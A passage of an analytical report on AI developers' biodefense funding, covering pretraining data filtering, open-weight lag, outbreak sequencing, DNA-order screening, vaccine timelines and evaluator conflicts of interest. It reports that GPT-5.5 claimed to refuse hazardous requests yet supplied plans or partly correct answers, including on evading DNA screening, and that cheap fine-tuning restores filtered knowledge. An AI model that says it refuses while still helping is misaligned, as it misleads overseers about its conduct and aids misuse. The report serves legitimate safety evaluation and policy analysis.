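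Foreign developers are a much bigger problem for liability than for a levy. Liability gives a foreign developer no reason to make its model safer if it doesn't fear being sued. A developer that escapes a levy leaves the fund with less money, but the masks and detection systems that other developers paid for still work against a pathogen made with its model.

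## The case that developers should limit the hazard first

Levies and grants pay for protection against models that developers have already decided to build. On another view, a developer's duty starts with the decision to build. The developer should first avoid creating dangerous biological capabilities, or at least keep them from spreading, just as the owner of a polluting factory should stop the leak before paying for the cleanup. Paying for masks and outbreak tests doesn't fulfill that duty.

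Bostrom and Sandbrink's group partly shared this view, calling for delaying dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* applies similar reasoning to models that anyone can download. It argues that releasing such models when they can help people make biological weapons would have a high expected death toll, because the necessary defenses don't exist yet. Better DNA screening would lower the risk, but only far more advanced biodefense would remove it. The post also lists benefits of open weights and doesn't simply call for a ban.

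### Why defenses may not make up for the danger

A pathogen can spread faster than people can make and distribute a countermeasure. If cases doubled every week, an outbreak would quadruple in the fourteen days that SecureBio's detection system now takes to produce a useful result. Over the 100 days in which CEPI hopes to have a vaccine ready, it would grow about 20,000-fold if nothing slowed it. Real outbreaks do slow, because people change their behavior and some become immune. Respirators and air filters can also be in place before an outbreak begins, so the speed of spread is a much stronger argument against relying on new vaccines than against relying on air filters.

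The public also bears this risk without having agreed to it. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders assesses a high-risk model's remaining danger and advises management on whether to release it, and a board committee oversees the decision. People who have never used ChatGPT have no say, but could die in a pandemic it helped cause. Paying for defenses may lower their risk but gives them no choice about it. However, patients waiting for new drugs haven't agreed to a delay either, so lack of consent is a better reason for public rules on releases than for any particular decision by a company.

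Defensive spending can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when the consequences are milder or fall on other people. A developer that has helped pay for an outbreak-detection network may approve a risky release more readily because its managers expect the network to detect any resulting outbreak early. Officials and journalists may also ask fewer questions about a company's models if they treat its biodefense grants as proof that it is responsible.

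There is some evidence that developers win praise for defensive work, but not that this leads to riskier releases. When NTI commended OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent, it listed the July biodefense summit as a practice other developers could copy. The summit helped the product's reputation even though it wasn't a safeguard on the product. But OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent as High capability without proof that it was, which is the opposite of what one would expect from moral hazard.

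OpenAI's written policy gives it little room to substitute outside defenses for safeguards on its models. For a High-capability biology model, OpenAI promised safeguards that would prevent users from gaining expert abilities, regardless of how well hospitals or detection systems work. Its broader promise, to release such a model only when it is confident that the risks are "sufficiently mitigated", is weaker because its leaders could one day decide that better outside defenses count as mitigation.

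The grants so far are too small to justify much confidence. If SecureBio's project succeeds, it will detect attacks sooner, but it won't prevent them or treat the victims. Taken to its conclusion, the moral hazard argument would also justify leaving society exposed so that developers stay worried. Moral hazard justifies watching release decisions closely, but it is a poor reason to turn down money for defenses.

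### Removing hazardous biology from training data

The most direct way to avoid creating a hazard is to keep a model from learning dangerous information. A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers usually teach it to refuse dangerous requests afterward, which leaves the knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until it stops refusing. Data filtering instead removes dangerous text before pretraining.

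Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues used a small classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the pretraining data, removed it, and trained new models from scratch. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, prose and coding didn't fall significantly.

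That is a modest effect on a model that had little knowledge of the subject to begin with. Hazardous text was also hard to define. The classifier that scored best on the team's artificial test documents made the filter worse when they added it as a second check on real documents. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

Researchers outside the large developers, at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, did test this in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Their strictest filter removed the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. A milder version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for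 training.

The filtered models did poorly on a public test of knowledge related to biological threats, with no visible loss elsewhere. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of threat-related text, over ten times as much as earlier methods could resist. But they could still use hazardous information they were given, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second method, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this. None of their defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

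Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a ten-thousand-step attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost only about $50 in rented computing. The attacker would still need suitable text and the skill to use it.

Filtering may work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. An ordinary model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to match their largest filtered model on medical text, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. The token-filtered model did about as well as guessing on medical exam questions, but its biology scores didn't noticeably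 fall. It had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have, so the trend may not hold for them.

Filtering matters even more for specialized biology models, because refusal training for them is still only theoretical, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. Filtering made the largest model worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but not other proteins. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and filtering made almost no difference for some other viral families. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost about $80 or less.

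Some developers already filter hazardous biosecurity material out of their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI did so for its open-weight model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that large developers have the resources to do this but are so secretive that outsiders can't tell whether they do.

Filtering is therefore better at stopping casual users than determined ones. This is useful because OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, and few of them could retrain a model. But with an open-weight model, one skilled person could restore the knowledge and post the retrained model for everyone else.

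### Restricting, guarding and delaying models

A developer can also create a capability and limit who gets it. The Federation of American Scientists lists monitoring combined with access rules that tighten as the risk rises as one of its policy options. OpenAI's trusted access works roughly this way. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that could separate public from trusted access more cleanly by concentrating hazardous knowledge in a small part of the model. The developer could remove that part from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

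These restrictions also have drawbacks. The forum post *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* supports urgent action against misuse, but acknowledges that controlling who can use AI models could centralize power and make society less resilient. For instance, a small public health laboratory that couldn't pass a company's vetting might lose access to a tool it needed in an outbreak.

Restricted release works only if nobody steals the weights. A thief who copied an unrestricted model would have its full abilities at once, without waiting for an open-weight developer to catch up. OpenAI says it limits staff access, controls what data can leave its systems, watches for intrusions and has a program against insider threats. These measures are sensible, but this is the company's own account, and outsiders can't judge from a list of controls how well they would hold up against a foreign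 intelligence service.

The simplest alternative is delay. OpenAI has said it might postpone a High-capability model, limit who can use it or turn off some features, "even if it disappoints users". The benefit of a delay depends on what defenders do with the time and on whether other developers wait too.

### How much time one company's restraint buys

The main reply to this case is that one company's restraint protects people only until someone else releases an equivalent model. If OpenAI withheld a dangerous model and an open-weight developer published a similar one months later, society would still need the same masks, tests and vaccines.

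The best-known estimate of the delay is from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, it found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated three months, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. A four-month lag means that the best open-weight (downloadable) model scores about as well as the best closed model did four months earlier. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are uncertain. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, but its plausible range is about 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap.

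The index measures general capability, and the lag in biology could be quite different. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026. SecureBio reports that models' measured abilities in biology and cybersecurity grow together, so the cybersecurity figure may be a better guide to biology than the index, though this is a guess.

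Tests can also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's estimate needed the same correction, the lag would be nearly eight months. The AI newsletter Interconnects adds that standard comparisons run models in simple setups, without the software tools that developers train them to use. Such tests may not show what people can do with either kind of model in practice.

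In some parts of biology there may be no lag. Developers typically release specialized tools such as protein models with open weights, so the best one may already be free to download. For chatbots, the lag could be longer in hazardous biology than in general if open-weight developers filter their training data well. The most important date is when a downloadable model first gives attackers substantial help, which is very hard to predict because the evidence on uplift is weak.

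### Months of delay and years of preparation

A lag of four months, or even eight, is too short for many defenses to be put in place. The new US rules on synthetic DNA take 340 days to come fully into effect. SecureBio needs a year just to demonstrate faster detection, and Sentinel Bio's target for DNA screening is 2030. The Belfer Center wants the federal government to license sensitive laboratory equipment and track its transfer, a system that officials would have to build from scratch.

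One company therefore can't hold back the danger until the defenses are ready. But developers will keep releasing more capable models during the years when the defenses are incomplete, and that is a reason for restraint. Restraint would delay the danger longer if several leading developers practiced it together. Open-weight developers might then progress more slowly too, to the extent that they learn from the leaders' public models.

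The lag can also make a developer's warning more useful. Tests of a closed model show roughly what downloadable models may be able to do some months later. If the developer withheld the model and shared its findings, four months might be enough for DNA companies to update their screening software or for health agencies to buy more respirators.

In its 2026 action plan, OpenAI wrote that societies will need AI to strengthen preparedness faster than it increases risk. Slowing the growth of the risk would also help meet that standard. A developer could keep its biodefense grants from becoming an excuse for riskier releases by deciding on each release as if it had made no grants, and by counting an outside defense only after independent tests show that it works.

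## Whether developers' money and models can close the gap

Few of the defenses that AI developers have funded have been tested independently. Useful evidence still exists for each layer of defense, including a Microsoft-led study of DNA screening and an Ebola outbreak in which vaccine makers had to act on their plans for speed. This evidence suggests that money and AI models solve different problems, and that fixing some of the weakest points requires neither.

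### Detecting outbreaks sooner

SecureBio's project is the easiest to assess because it has a target and a deadline. qPCR, a common infection test, uses probes that bind only to the genome of a chosen pathogen, so it often misses new pathogens, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. In metagenomic sequencing, a laboratory breaks all the DNA and RNA in a sample into short fragments, reads them and compares them with databases of known organisms. The laboratory can then examine any fragments that don't match more closely. SecureBio also has software that searches for signs of genetic engineering.

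The 2026 Ebola outbreak showed the weakness of testing only for listed pathogens, because its cause was the rare Bundibugyo virus. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) tracks how quickly tests, treatments and vaccines become available in an emergency. Its *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) describes a "critical detection gap" and attributes it to GeneXpert, a common testing platform.

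SecureBio samples both wastewater and people's noses. Wastewater carries traces from thousands of people who don't have to volunteer, but it contains less of the pathogen, so the laboratory has to read much more genetic material to find it. IFP estimates that a laboratory can turn a nasal swab into data in under 24 hours and a wastewater sample in under 48, but someone has to collect the swabs one person at a time.

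The OpenAI Foundation's grant is meant to expand SecureBio's sequencing and cut the time between sample and usable result from fourteen days to three. Three days seems realistic given IFP's laboratory times, although SecureBio must also fit transport and analysis into that period.

The value of those 11 days depends on how fast the disease spreads. If infections double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by 2^(d/T). The table shows what happens if 1,000 people are infected when SecureBio takes its sample:

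| Infections double every | Infections at an alert after 3 days | Infections at an alert after 14 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2,000 | About 25,400 | About 13 |
| 7 days | About 1,350 | 4,000 | About 3 |

An alert 11 days sooner would therefore come when the fast outbreak had about one-thirteenth as many infections and the slower one had about a third as many.

This calculation assumes steady growth, a sample that contains enough of the pathogen to detect, and no other warning. The last assumption often fails because doctors notice diseases that quickly make people very ill, and health agencies have become faster at reporting them. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) estimates that the delay between the first case and a report to the World Health Organization was three months in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, one month for COVID-19, and less than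 two weeks for Bundibugyo. Sequencing should help most with a disease that spreads widely before anyone looks seriously ill.

A slow system could make up for its delay only by finding the pathogen while it was rarer. If infections doubled every three days, a fourteen-day system would have to detect the pathogen at about a thirteenth of the prevalence to raise the alarm as early as a three-day system. Assuming the number of reads needed is inversely proportional to prevalence, that would mean paying for about 13 times as much sequencing. The cost of supplies already limits how much SecureBio can sequence, so it makes sense to work on speed.

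The system's sensitivity, meaning how rare a pathogen it can detect, is less certain. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes a statistical model that estimates sensitivity for wastewater. The grant will also pay for tests of the whole process, whose results should be more convincing than a model's estimates.

Even if SecureBio meets all its targets, most places will remain uncovered. A national system would cost far more, as SecureBio acknowledges, and IFP has put a price on one for the United States. It wants the federal government to spend up to $100 million a year for two to three years on building a metagenomic surveillance system. Its main items are:

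- $44 million for nasal swabs from travelers at 20 airports;
- $10 million for aircraft wastewater at six airports;
- $26 million for respiratory samples from patients who tested negative for known pathogens.

In IFP's simulations, the swabs would detect a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015% of air travelers, and aircraft wastewater would do so before it had infected 0.04%. These forecasts give a sense of what the money could buy, though a network at American airports would detect a disease spreading abroad only after infected people had flown in. SecureBio's $17.2 million is about a fifth of the $80 million for these three items.

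AI can help interpret the results. IFP imagines software picking a few hundred unusual fragments out of billions. An AI agent would then dismiss most of them and send one to a human expert because its predicted protein resembles part of a flu virus. But a better language model would do little to speed up the transport and laboratory work, where SecureBio expects to save much of its time.

The larger shortage is of money for sequencing. IFP says that the US government already collects thousands of suitable samples a week, but that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can spend its current funding only on tests for particular pathogens. Philanthropy has filled some of the gap. Coefficient Giving provides most of SecureBio's funding, and other donors support its partner laboratories, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*.

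### Screening DNA orders

Microsoft is the clearest example of an AI developer improving a defense outside its own models. In 2023, its researchers realized that the software that DNA makers use to check orders often missed dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. They warned federal experts and trusted organizations, including an industry group for DNA makers, and worked on a fix before making the problem public, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

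In October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. They tested screening software on AI-designed versions of known "proteins of concern". They used three freely available design models to produce 76,080 sequences based on 72 proteins, mostly toxins, and sent them to four developers of screening software. Nobody made the proteins. The team instead used another AI tool to predict their shapes and estimate which ones were more likely to work.

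Before the fix, two of the four tools did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most of the variants through, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one tool flagged only about 23%. The 100% in her headline refers only to the worst result for variants of a single toxin.

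Three of the developers then updated their software. Ticong gives an average detection rate of 72% after the updates. That figure appears to cover all the variants, including many that probably wouldn't work. For the variants more likely to work, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues give an average of 97% in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The 97% matters more for safety, but it still means the software missed about 3% of these variants.

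Those misses may be less dangerous than they sound. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* notes that the whole study took place on computers, so it's unclear whether any variant would have worked. Natalio Krasnogor, a professor at Newcastle University, told Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that producing enough of a working toxin from a sequence takes expertise, equipment, time and money. He still wants society to deal with the risk before AI makes those steps easier. James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, who co-wrote the study, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins.

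Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that the updated software works against widely used design tools, but concluded that better design tools could defeat it.

For now, the larger weakness is that some suppliers don't screen at all. Suppose 80% of suppliers screened their orders, roughly Sentinel Bio's target for 2030, and their software caught 97% of dangerous orders. If dangerous orders were spread evenly among suppliers, screening would stop about 78% of them. Perfect software would raise this only to 80%, while getting every supplier to screen would raise it to 97%. Universal screening would probably help even more than this, because people with bad intentions have a reason to look for suppliers that don't screen.

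Benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, create a similar problem because no outside company sees the order. Money alone can't close either gap, and the new US rules don't cover private buyers.

AI developers can also add protection earlier. Jaime Yassif of NTI wants safeguards in protein design tools, which would catch some problems before anyone placed an order. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, worries that too much attention to software flaws could distract people from the possibility of secret state weapons programs. A government can make its own DNA, so against that threat, vaccines and protective equipment would matter more than screening.

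### Making vaccines and treatments

In CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, deputy chief executive Aurélia Nguyen calls the Bundibugyo outbreak a "real-world stress test" of the organization's goal of having a vaccine within 100 days. WHO declared an international emergency on May 17, 2026. One hundred days later, on August 25, there was no approved vaccine against the virus, and cases were still rising.

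The early steps were nevertheless very fast. Lurie and Kelland report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that researchers gave the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case. This took more than twice as long in the West African epidemic, even though scientists had already begun developing a vaccine. Both work for CEPI, which funded much of the new research, but other organizations' records support the main dates.

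The table shows how far each step had progressed by day 100. The last column is a judgment about current AI models, not a measurement.

| Step | The 2026 Ebola response | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Scientists adapted existing vaccine platforms, and CEPI issued its first contracts within two weeks | Comparing and choosing designs |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Researchers had limited access to animal models and trouble moving samples | Planning experiments and analyzing results |
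| Making trial doses | The Serum Institute of India made enough vaccine substance for the first trials in 14 days | Little so far |
| First human trials | Two vaccines had entered trials | Writing protocols and analyzing data |
| Late trials and approval | Partners were still preparing a larger trial of the new vaccines | Preparing documents and analyzing data |
| Delivery | Case reporting and contact tracing were too weak to support a vaccine campaign | Planning where supplies should go |

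Vaccine design was already fast before today's AI models existed. CEPI notes that Moderna designed its COVID vaccine in 36 hours. If design also took 36 hours of the 80 days before the first Bundibugyo dose, an instant design from a model would have saved less than 2% of that time.

Many of the later delays were physical or legal. Laboratories had samples from Ebola survivors and the materials to measure immunity, but they lost time arranging transport and agreements between countries. CEPI also says that scientists still can't measure an immune response quickly. Although an AI model can analyze a volunteer's blood test in minutes, researchers still have to wait for the volunteer's body to respond.

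AI could help more by improving vaccine designs than by speeding them up. A vaccine that fails in trials can delay a response by months, so a model that helped scientists reject weak candidates early would be valuable even if it saved no time on design. When this outbreak began, scientists had little data on how the fastest vaccine platforms would perform against Bundibugyo. AI could also help them prepare candidates for more of these rare viruses before outbreaks begin, which is the kind of work Red Queen Bio was founded to do.

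Each candidate would still need expensive tests. CEPI set aside about $60 million for Bundibugyo vaccines, including up to $50 million for Moderna's, according to Nation Thailand's *CEPI allocates about US$60 million for Bundibugyo Ebola vaccines*. Moderna's share covers laboratory work, early trials and manufacturing, and could support later trials if the first results are good. Red Queen Bio raised $15 million in its first large funding round, less than a third of the maximum CEPI set aside for Moderna's vaccine alone.

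There is little evidence so far that AI sped up the Ebola response. Twelve days after the emergency began, OpenAI announced that it was giving CEPI access to GPT-Rosalind. In its briefing on the first 100 days, CEPI credits earlier research on related viruses, existing vaccine platforms, and networks of laboratories and trial sites that it had organized in advance. It doesn't mention GPT-Rosalind. CEPI's staff may have found the model useful for reading or analysis, but neither organization appears to have reported that the model made a vaccine arrive sooner.

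Much of the progress involved older products. A trial of two antiviral therapies, remdesivir and an antibody called MBP134, enrolled its 200th patient within 14 weeks, making it the fastest randomized trial of Ebola treatments so far, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026). In July, WHO's advisers recommended a large trial of Ervebo, a vaccine licensed for another kind of Ebola, after new data suggested it might offer some protection against Bundibugyo, though there was still no reliable evidence that it protects people. The Congo was allocated 70,000 doses from a stockpile, 20,000 for the trial and 50,000 for health and other frontline workers. These doses were available because someone had paid for them before the outbreak.

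Lurie and Kelland wrote that CEPI needed $128 million in emergency funding for the new vaccines and that late-stage trials would otherwise face "life-threatening delays". CEPI wants to bring at least two vaccines to emergency authorization, according to its *Bundibugyo RD funding appeal*. Gavi, which finances vaccines for lower-income countries, had offered up to $40 million for early access to doses and for later purchases. In CEPI's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness*, a Gavi director described this kind of funding as "buying speed, capacity and access".

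OpenAI wrote in its action plan that "biology is physical," and it left testing sites and manufacturing largely to governments. But a developer could also help fund these parts of vaccine development, even though its own product can't do them.

### Masks, respirators and clean air

Respirators and air filters don't need a new design for each virus, so they avoid most of the delays that hold back vaccines. AI may help to improve them, but good ones already exist. The work is mainly buying equipment, storing it in places such as hospitals, training people to use it and installing it in buildings, and a better model won't do those things.

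A developer that spent $17.2 million, the size of the SecureBio grant, could buy about 570,000 reusable respirators at an assumed price of $30 each. These could go to nurses, ambulance crews and people who keep water and electricity running. The real cost would be higher, because someone would have to store the respirators, check that they fit, replace worn parts and teach people to use them.

Public money for some of that preparation is at risk. Buntz reports that the Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the main US preparedness agency by $356 million and end the Hospital Preparedness Program. The request would spare the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's reserve of medical supplies, but if Congress agreed to it, hospitals could lose federal help in preparing for an emergency.

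The cost of cleaner air is harder to estimate because buildings vary so much. An AI developer is unlikely to refit a whole country's schools and offices, but it could pay for trials in some schools, clinics and care homes to measure how much air filters or germicidal ultraviolet light reduce infections. Good results would give building owners a reason to spend their own money, since cleaner air could also cut ordinary winter illness.

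This equipment would also make early detection more useful. An alert that comes 11 days sooner helps most if people can act on it that day. If hospitals have to order respirators after the alert, they may lose much of the time that faster sequencing saved.

### What better preparedness would cost

The available cost estimates cover very different things:

| Need | Date and scope | Cost |
|---|---|---|
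| US metagenomic surveillance | IFP's proposal, linked to the 2026 federal budget; two to three years of construction | Up to $100 million a year |
| New Bundibugyo vaccines | CEPI's appeal, August 2026; one outbreak | $128 million in emergency funding |
| African countries' response to the same outbreak | Plan by WHO and Africa's public health agency, June to November 2026 | $518 million, with $333.2 million paid out by late August |

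These sums pay for one country's detection network and the response to one outbreak. Preparing factories, hospitals and stocks of equipment in advance for a wide range of pathogens would cost far more.

OpenAI and its Foundation are known to have put between $17 million and $63 million in cash into biodefense. Even the higher figure is about half of CEPI's Ebola appeal and less than a fifth of the proposed cut to the US preparedness agency. The two AI companies' pledges to the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab are larger, but they aren't cash.

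A large pandemic costs far more than any of these defenses. CEPI puts the toll of COVID-19 at 15 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output. If there were a 1% chance each year of another pandemic that costly, the expected loss would be $138 billion a year, and a $100 million detection network would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 0.1%. Much of the benefit would go to people outside the country that paid, which helps explain why governments spend too little.

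Developers' money could probably do the most for detection. The technology works well enough to expand, and the government already collects many of the samples. IFP's $100 million is a tenth of what the OpenAI Foundation expected to invest in its first year of larger spending. The CDC would have to share its samples, and someone would have to keep paying after construction ends, but a developer could cover the first years while Congress decides whether to take over the funding.

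Protective equipment is also a good use of developers' money, partly because they have given it so little attention. Stockpiles for essential workers would help against almost any respiratory pathogen, and a few million dollars could pay for better evidence on clean air.

AI developers could probably contribute most to vaccines by giving CEPI cash that it could spend as soon as an emergency begins. CEPI's appeal for Ebola would have taken about an eighth of the Foundation's $1 billion. Developers' models are likely to matter more in the years between outbreaks, when scientists have time to test their output.

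AI developers can help DNA screening more with expertise and political support than with money. Other developers could follow Microsoft and assign staff to look for flaws in screening software. Sam Altman has backed mandatory screening, and a law that covered private buyers and benchtop DNA synthesizers would probably strengthen screening more than any grant from OpenAI.

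## Whether the funding compromises those who evaluate the models

SecureBio's detection team received the OpenAI Foundation's largest known biodefense grant. Another SecureBio team tests OpenAI's models for biological danger, sometimes before their release. The public can't examine an unreleased model, so it depends on evaluators like SecureBio to report honestly on what the model can do. An evaluator that takes a developer's money has a conflict of interest because the money could sway its judgment.

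Two other organizations are in a similar position. OpenAI partly owns Red Queen Bio, which helped it test GPT-5 in a laboratory. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) praised OpenAI's safety practices in 2025 and received a grant from the company in 2026.

### SecureBio's firewall

SecureBio says that it keeps the two teams' leaders, budgets and deliverables separate, and that the grant puts no limits on what any part of the organization may research, publish or say. The head of the detection team adds that he keeps the money in a separate account and that nobody on his team reviews the model evaluations before they go out. The Foundation required that the grant be used only for detection, and it asked to see SecureBio's policies to check that they protected the evaluators well enough.

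The evaluators also have their own rules, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI. SecureBio promises never to accept payment that depends on its results, and to state in every public report whether anyone paid for the work. The developer sees the report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but it can't remove unfavorable results. SecureBio keeps some test questions to itself, which lets it check whether a model does suspiciously well on the others.

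These rules should stop a developer from openly buying a good report. Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, has a stricter rule about grants. It charges developers for evaluations but refuses grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). SecureBio could have taken the grant under that rule only by treating the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI company as different organizations.

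It would be a stretch to call the OpenAI Foundation independent of OpenAI. The head of detection points out that the Foundation's endowment is a stake of roughly a quarter in the company, and that the two have almost identical boards. His discussions began in May 2025 with an OpenAI employee who worked on national security policy and later moved to the Foundation, as Wojciech Zaremba did. When the head of detection told his colleagues about the first call, their main response was that OpenAI could "maybe start with not making models that can do that".

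### What SecureBio published while the grant was pending

In April 2026, SecureBio evaluated GPT-5.5 before its release. The Foundation had been considering the grant for months and had given encouraging signs but hadn't decided. The leaders of the evaluation team knew this, so they had an obvious reason to evaluate OpenAI's model leniently.

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The model outperformed human experts on all four knowledge tests. SecureBio also found that it sometimes helped with requests it said it was refusing. In one protein-design task, the model stated a refusal in every run, but in many runs it then offered an "alternative" plan that met many of the original request's criteria. In a task about evading DNA screening, it refused at least in part 23% of the time, but even then it typically submitted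 a partly correct answer.

The head of detection considers this report the strongest evidence that the firewall works. It is good evidence because the criticism was specific and SecureBio published it when staying silent might have been better for its finances. The report's emphasis is less reassuring. Its opening summary describes "relatively robust refusals" and doesn't mention that some of them contained the answer. The summary does warn that rewording a request could weaken the refusals, and it calls the model's potential to help experts plan "a critical biosecurity consideration". Someone who read only the summary would learn that the safeguards had weaknesses, but not the most surprising one. The evaluators may simply have thought other findings mattered more, and we can't tell from one report whether the pending grant affected that choice.

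SecureBio was also critical of OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that after the model's limited release in June 2026, it refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. In the same report, SecureBio thanked OpenAI for the opportunity and said it expected its analysis to help OpenAI "continue to deploy AI models that lessen the risk of biological misuse". That wording is generous given the refusal rate, though polite thanks are common in this kind of work.

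OpenAI doesn't appear to have punished SecureBio for the GPT-5.5 report. GPT-5.5 refused so often during that evaluation that SecureBio's experts had trouble measuring its knowledge. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a version without trained refusals, which let the experts test the model's abilities more fully. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but the decision would encourage an evaluator worried about losing access.

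### What the firewall leaves open

The firewall separates the detection grant from the evaluators, but AI developers have other ways to influence them:

| Connection | Who controls it | Which SecureBio team depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection grant | OpenAI Foundation | Detection |
| Payment for model evaluations | The developer whose model SecureBio tests | Evaluation |
| Access to unreleased models | The developer whose model SecureBio tests | Evaluation |
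| Grant for the Virology Capabilities Test | AI Safety Fund, which developers helped pay for | Evaluation |

The payments for evaluations are a more direct conflict of interest than the grant. SecureBio's head of detection says AI companies usually pay when SecureBio evaluates their models, and that OpenAI covered the costs of the GPT-5.5 work. No firewall separates those payments from the people who write the reports. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says many evaluators are small enough to become financially dependent on the AI companies they assess.

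The head of detection worries most about access. Developers decide who may test an unreleased model and under what conditions, which gives evaluators a strong reason to stay on good terms with them. He isn't close to the evaluation team's work, but his impression is that developers often allow little time for testing, or provide only a version with its safeguards on. A grant from a neutral source wouldn't fix this, because even a well-funded evaluator needs the developer's permission.

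SecureBio also has income from government contracts. In February 2026, the European Commission's AI Office chose a group that includes SecureBio and is led by the nonprofit FAR.AI to develop tests for biological threats. SecureBio (2026) describes this as its second major government contract for such work, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Government contracts make evaluators less dependent on a developer's money, but they still need the developer's permission to test its models.

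The detection team also depends on its funder, because its grant covers one year and it will probably want more money when the grant ends. The head of detection estimates that refusing money connected to OpenAI would have delayed the work by about six months. If SecureBio had also refused money connected to the other AI companies, including donations from Anthropic employees, he thinks it would have had to shrink the project drastically or do work it considered less valuable. A commenter on his account suggested that a multi-year grant would have been a better sign of independence. He replied that SecureBio had asked for only one year, and that this might have been a strategic mistake.

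Funding can affect an evaluation even if nobody threatens to withdraw it. An evaluator whose colleagues need a grant renewed may choose a milder adjective, or put an awkward result on page 20, without consciously thinking of the grant. The head of detection calls this "subtle drift" and thinks it is the real danger. He has promised to speak out, and if necessary resign, if anyone uses the detection money to put pressure on the evaluators. That promise would help with an explicit threat, but drift might leave him nothing to object to. He has therefore asked readers to point out anything SecureBio publishes that is unfairly kind to OpenAI or Anthropic, or unfairly harsh because SecureBio is overcompensating.

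The two teams also share a name and a reputation, so separating their budgets cannot prevent people from suspecting that OpenAI's money has influenced SecureBio. People who suspect this may dismiss a favorable evaluation even when it is accurate. The same commenter thought a journalist could easily describe SecureBio as being in bed with OpenAI.

The head of detection worried most that OpenAI might cite the grant to relieve pressure for costlier safety measures, even though the grant came from the Foundation. He thought its publicity value was modest, because many people regard engineered pathogens as science fiction and OpenAI could win more goodwill by paying for children's museum tickets. He accepted the money because he expected the benefit of earlier warning of an attack to outweigh the harm of reduced pressure on OpenAI. His judgment is reasonable for the detection work, but most of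 the risk falls on people who rely on the evaluations.

### Red Queen Bio's test of GPT-5

Red Queen Bio has a closer financial tie to OpenAI than SecureBio does. On December 16, 2025, about a month after the investment became public, Red Queen Bio and OpenAI reported a joint test of whether GPT-5 could improve real laboratory work. They used harmless material and chose molecular cloning, a routine way to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria so that the bacteria copy it.

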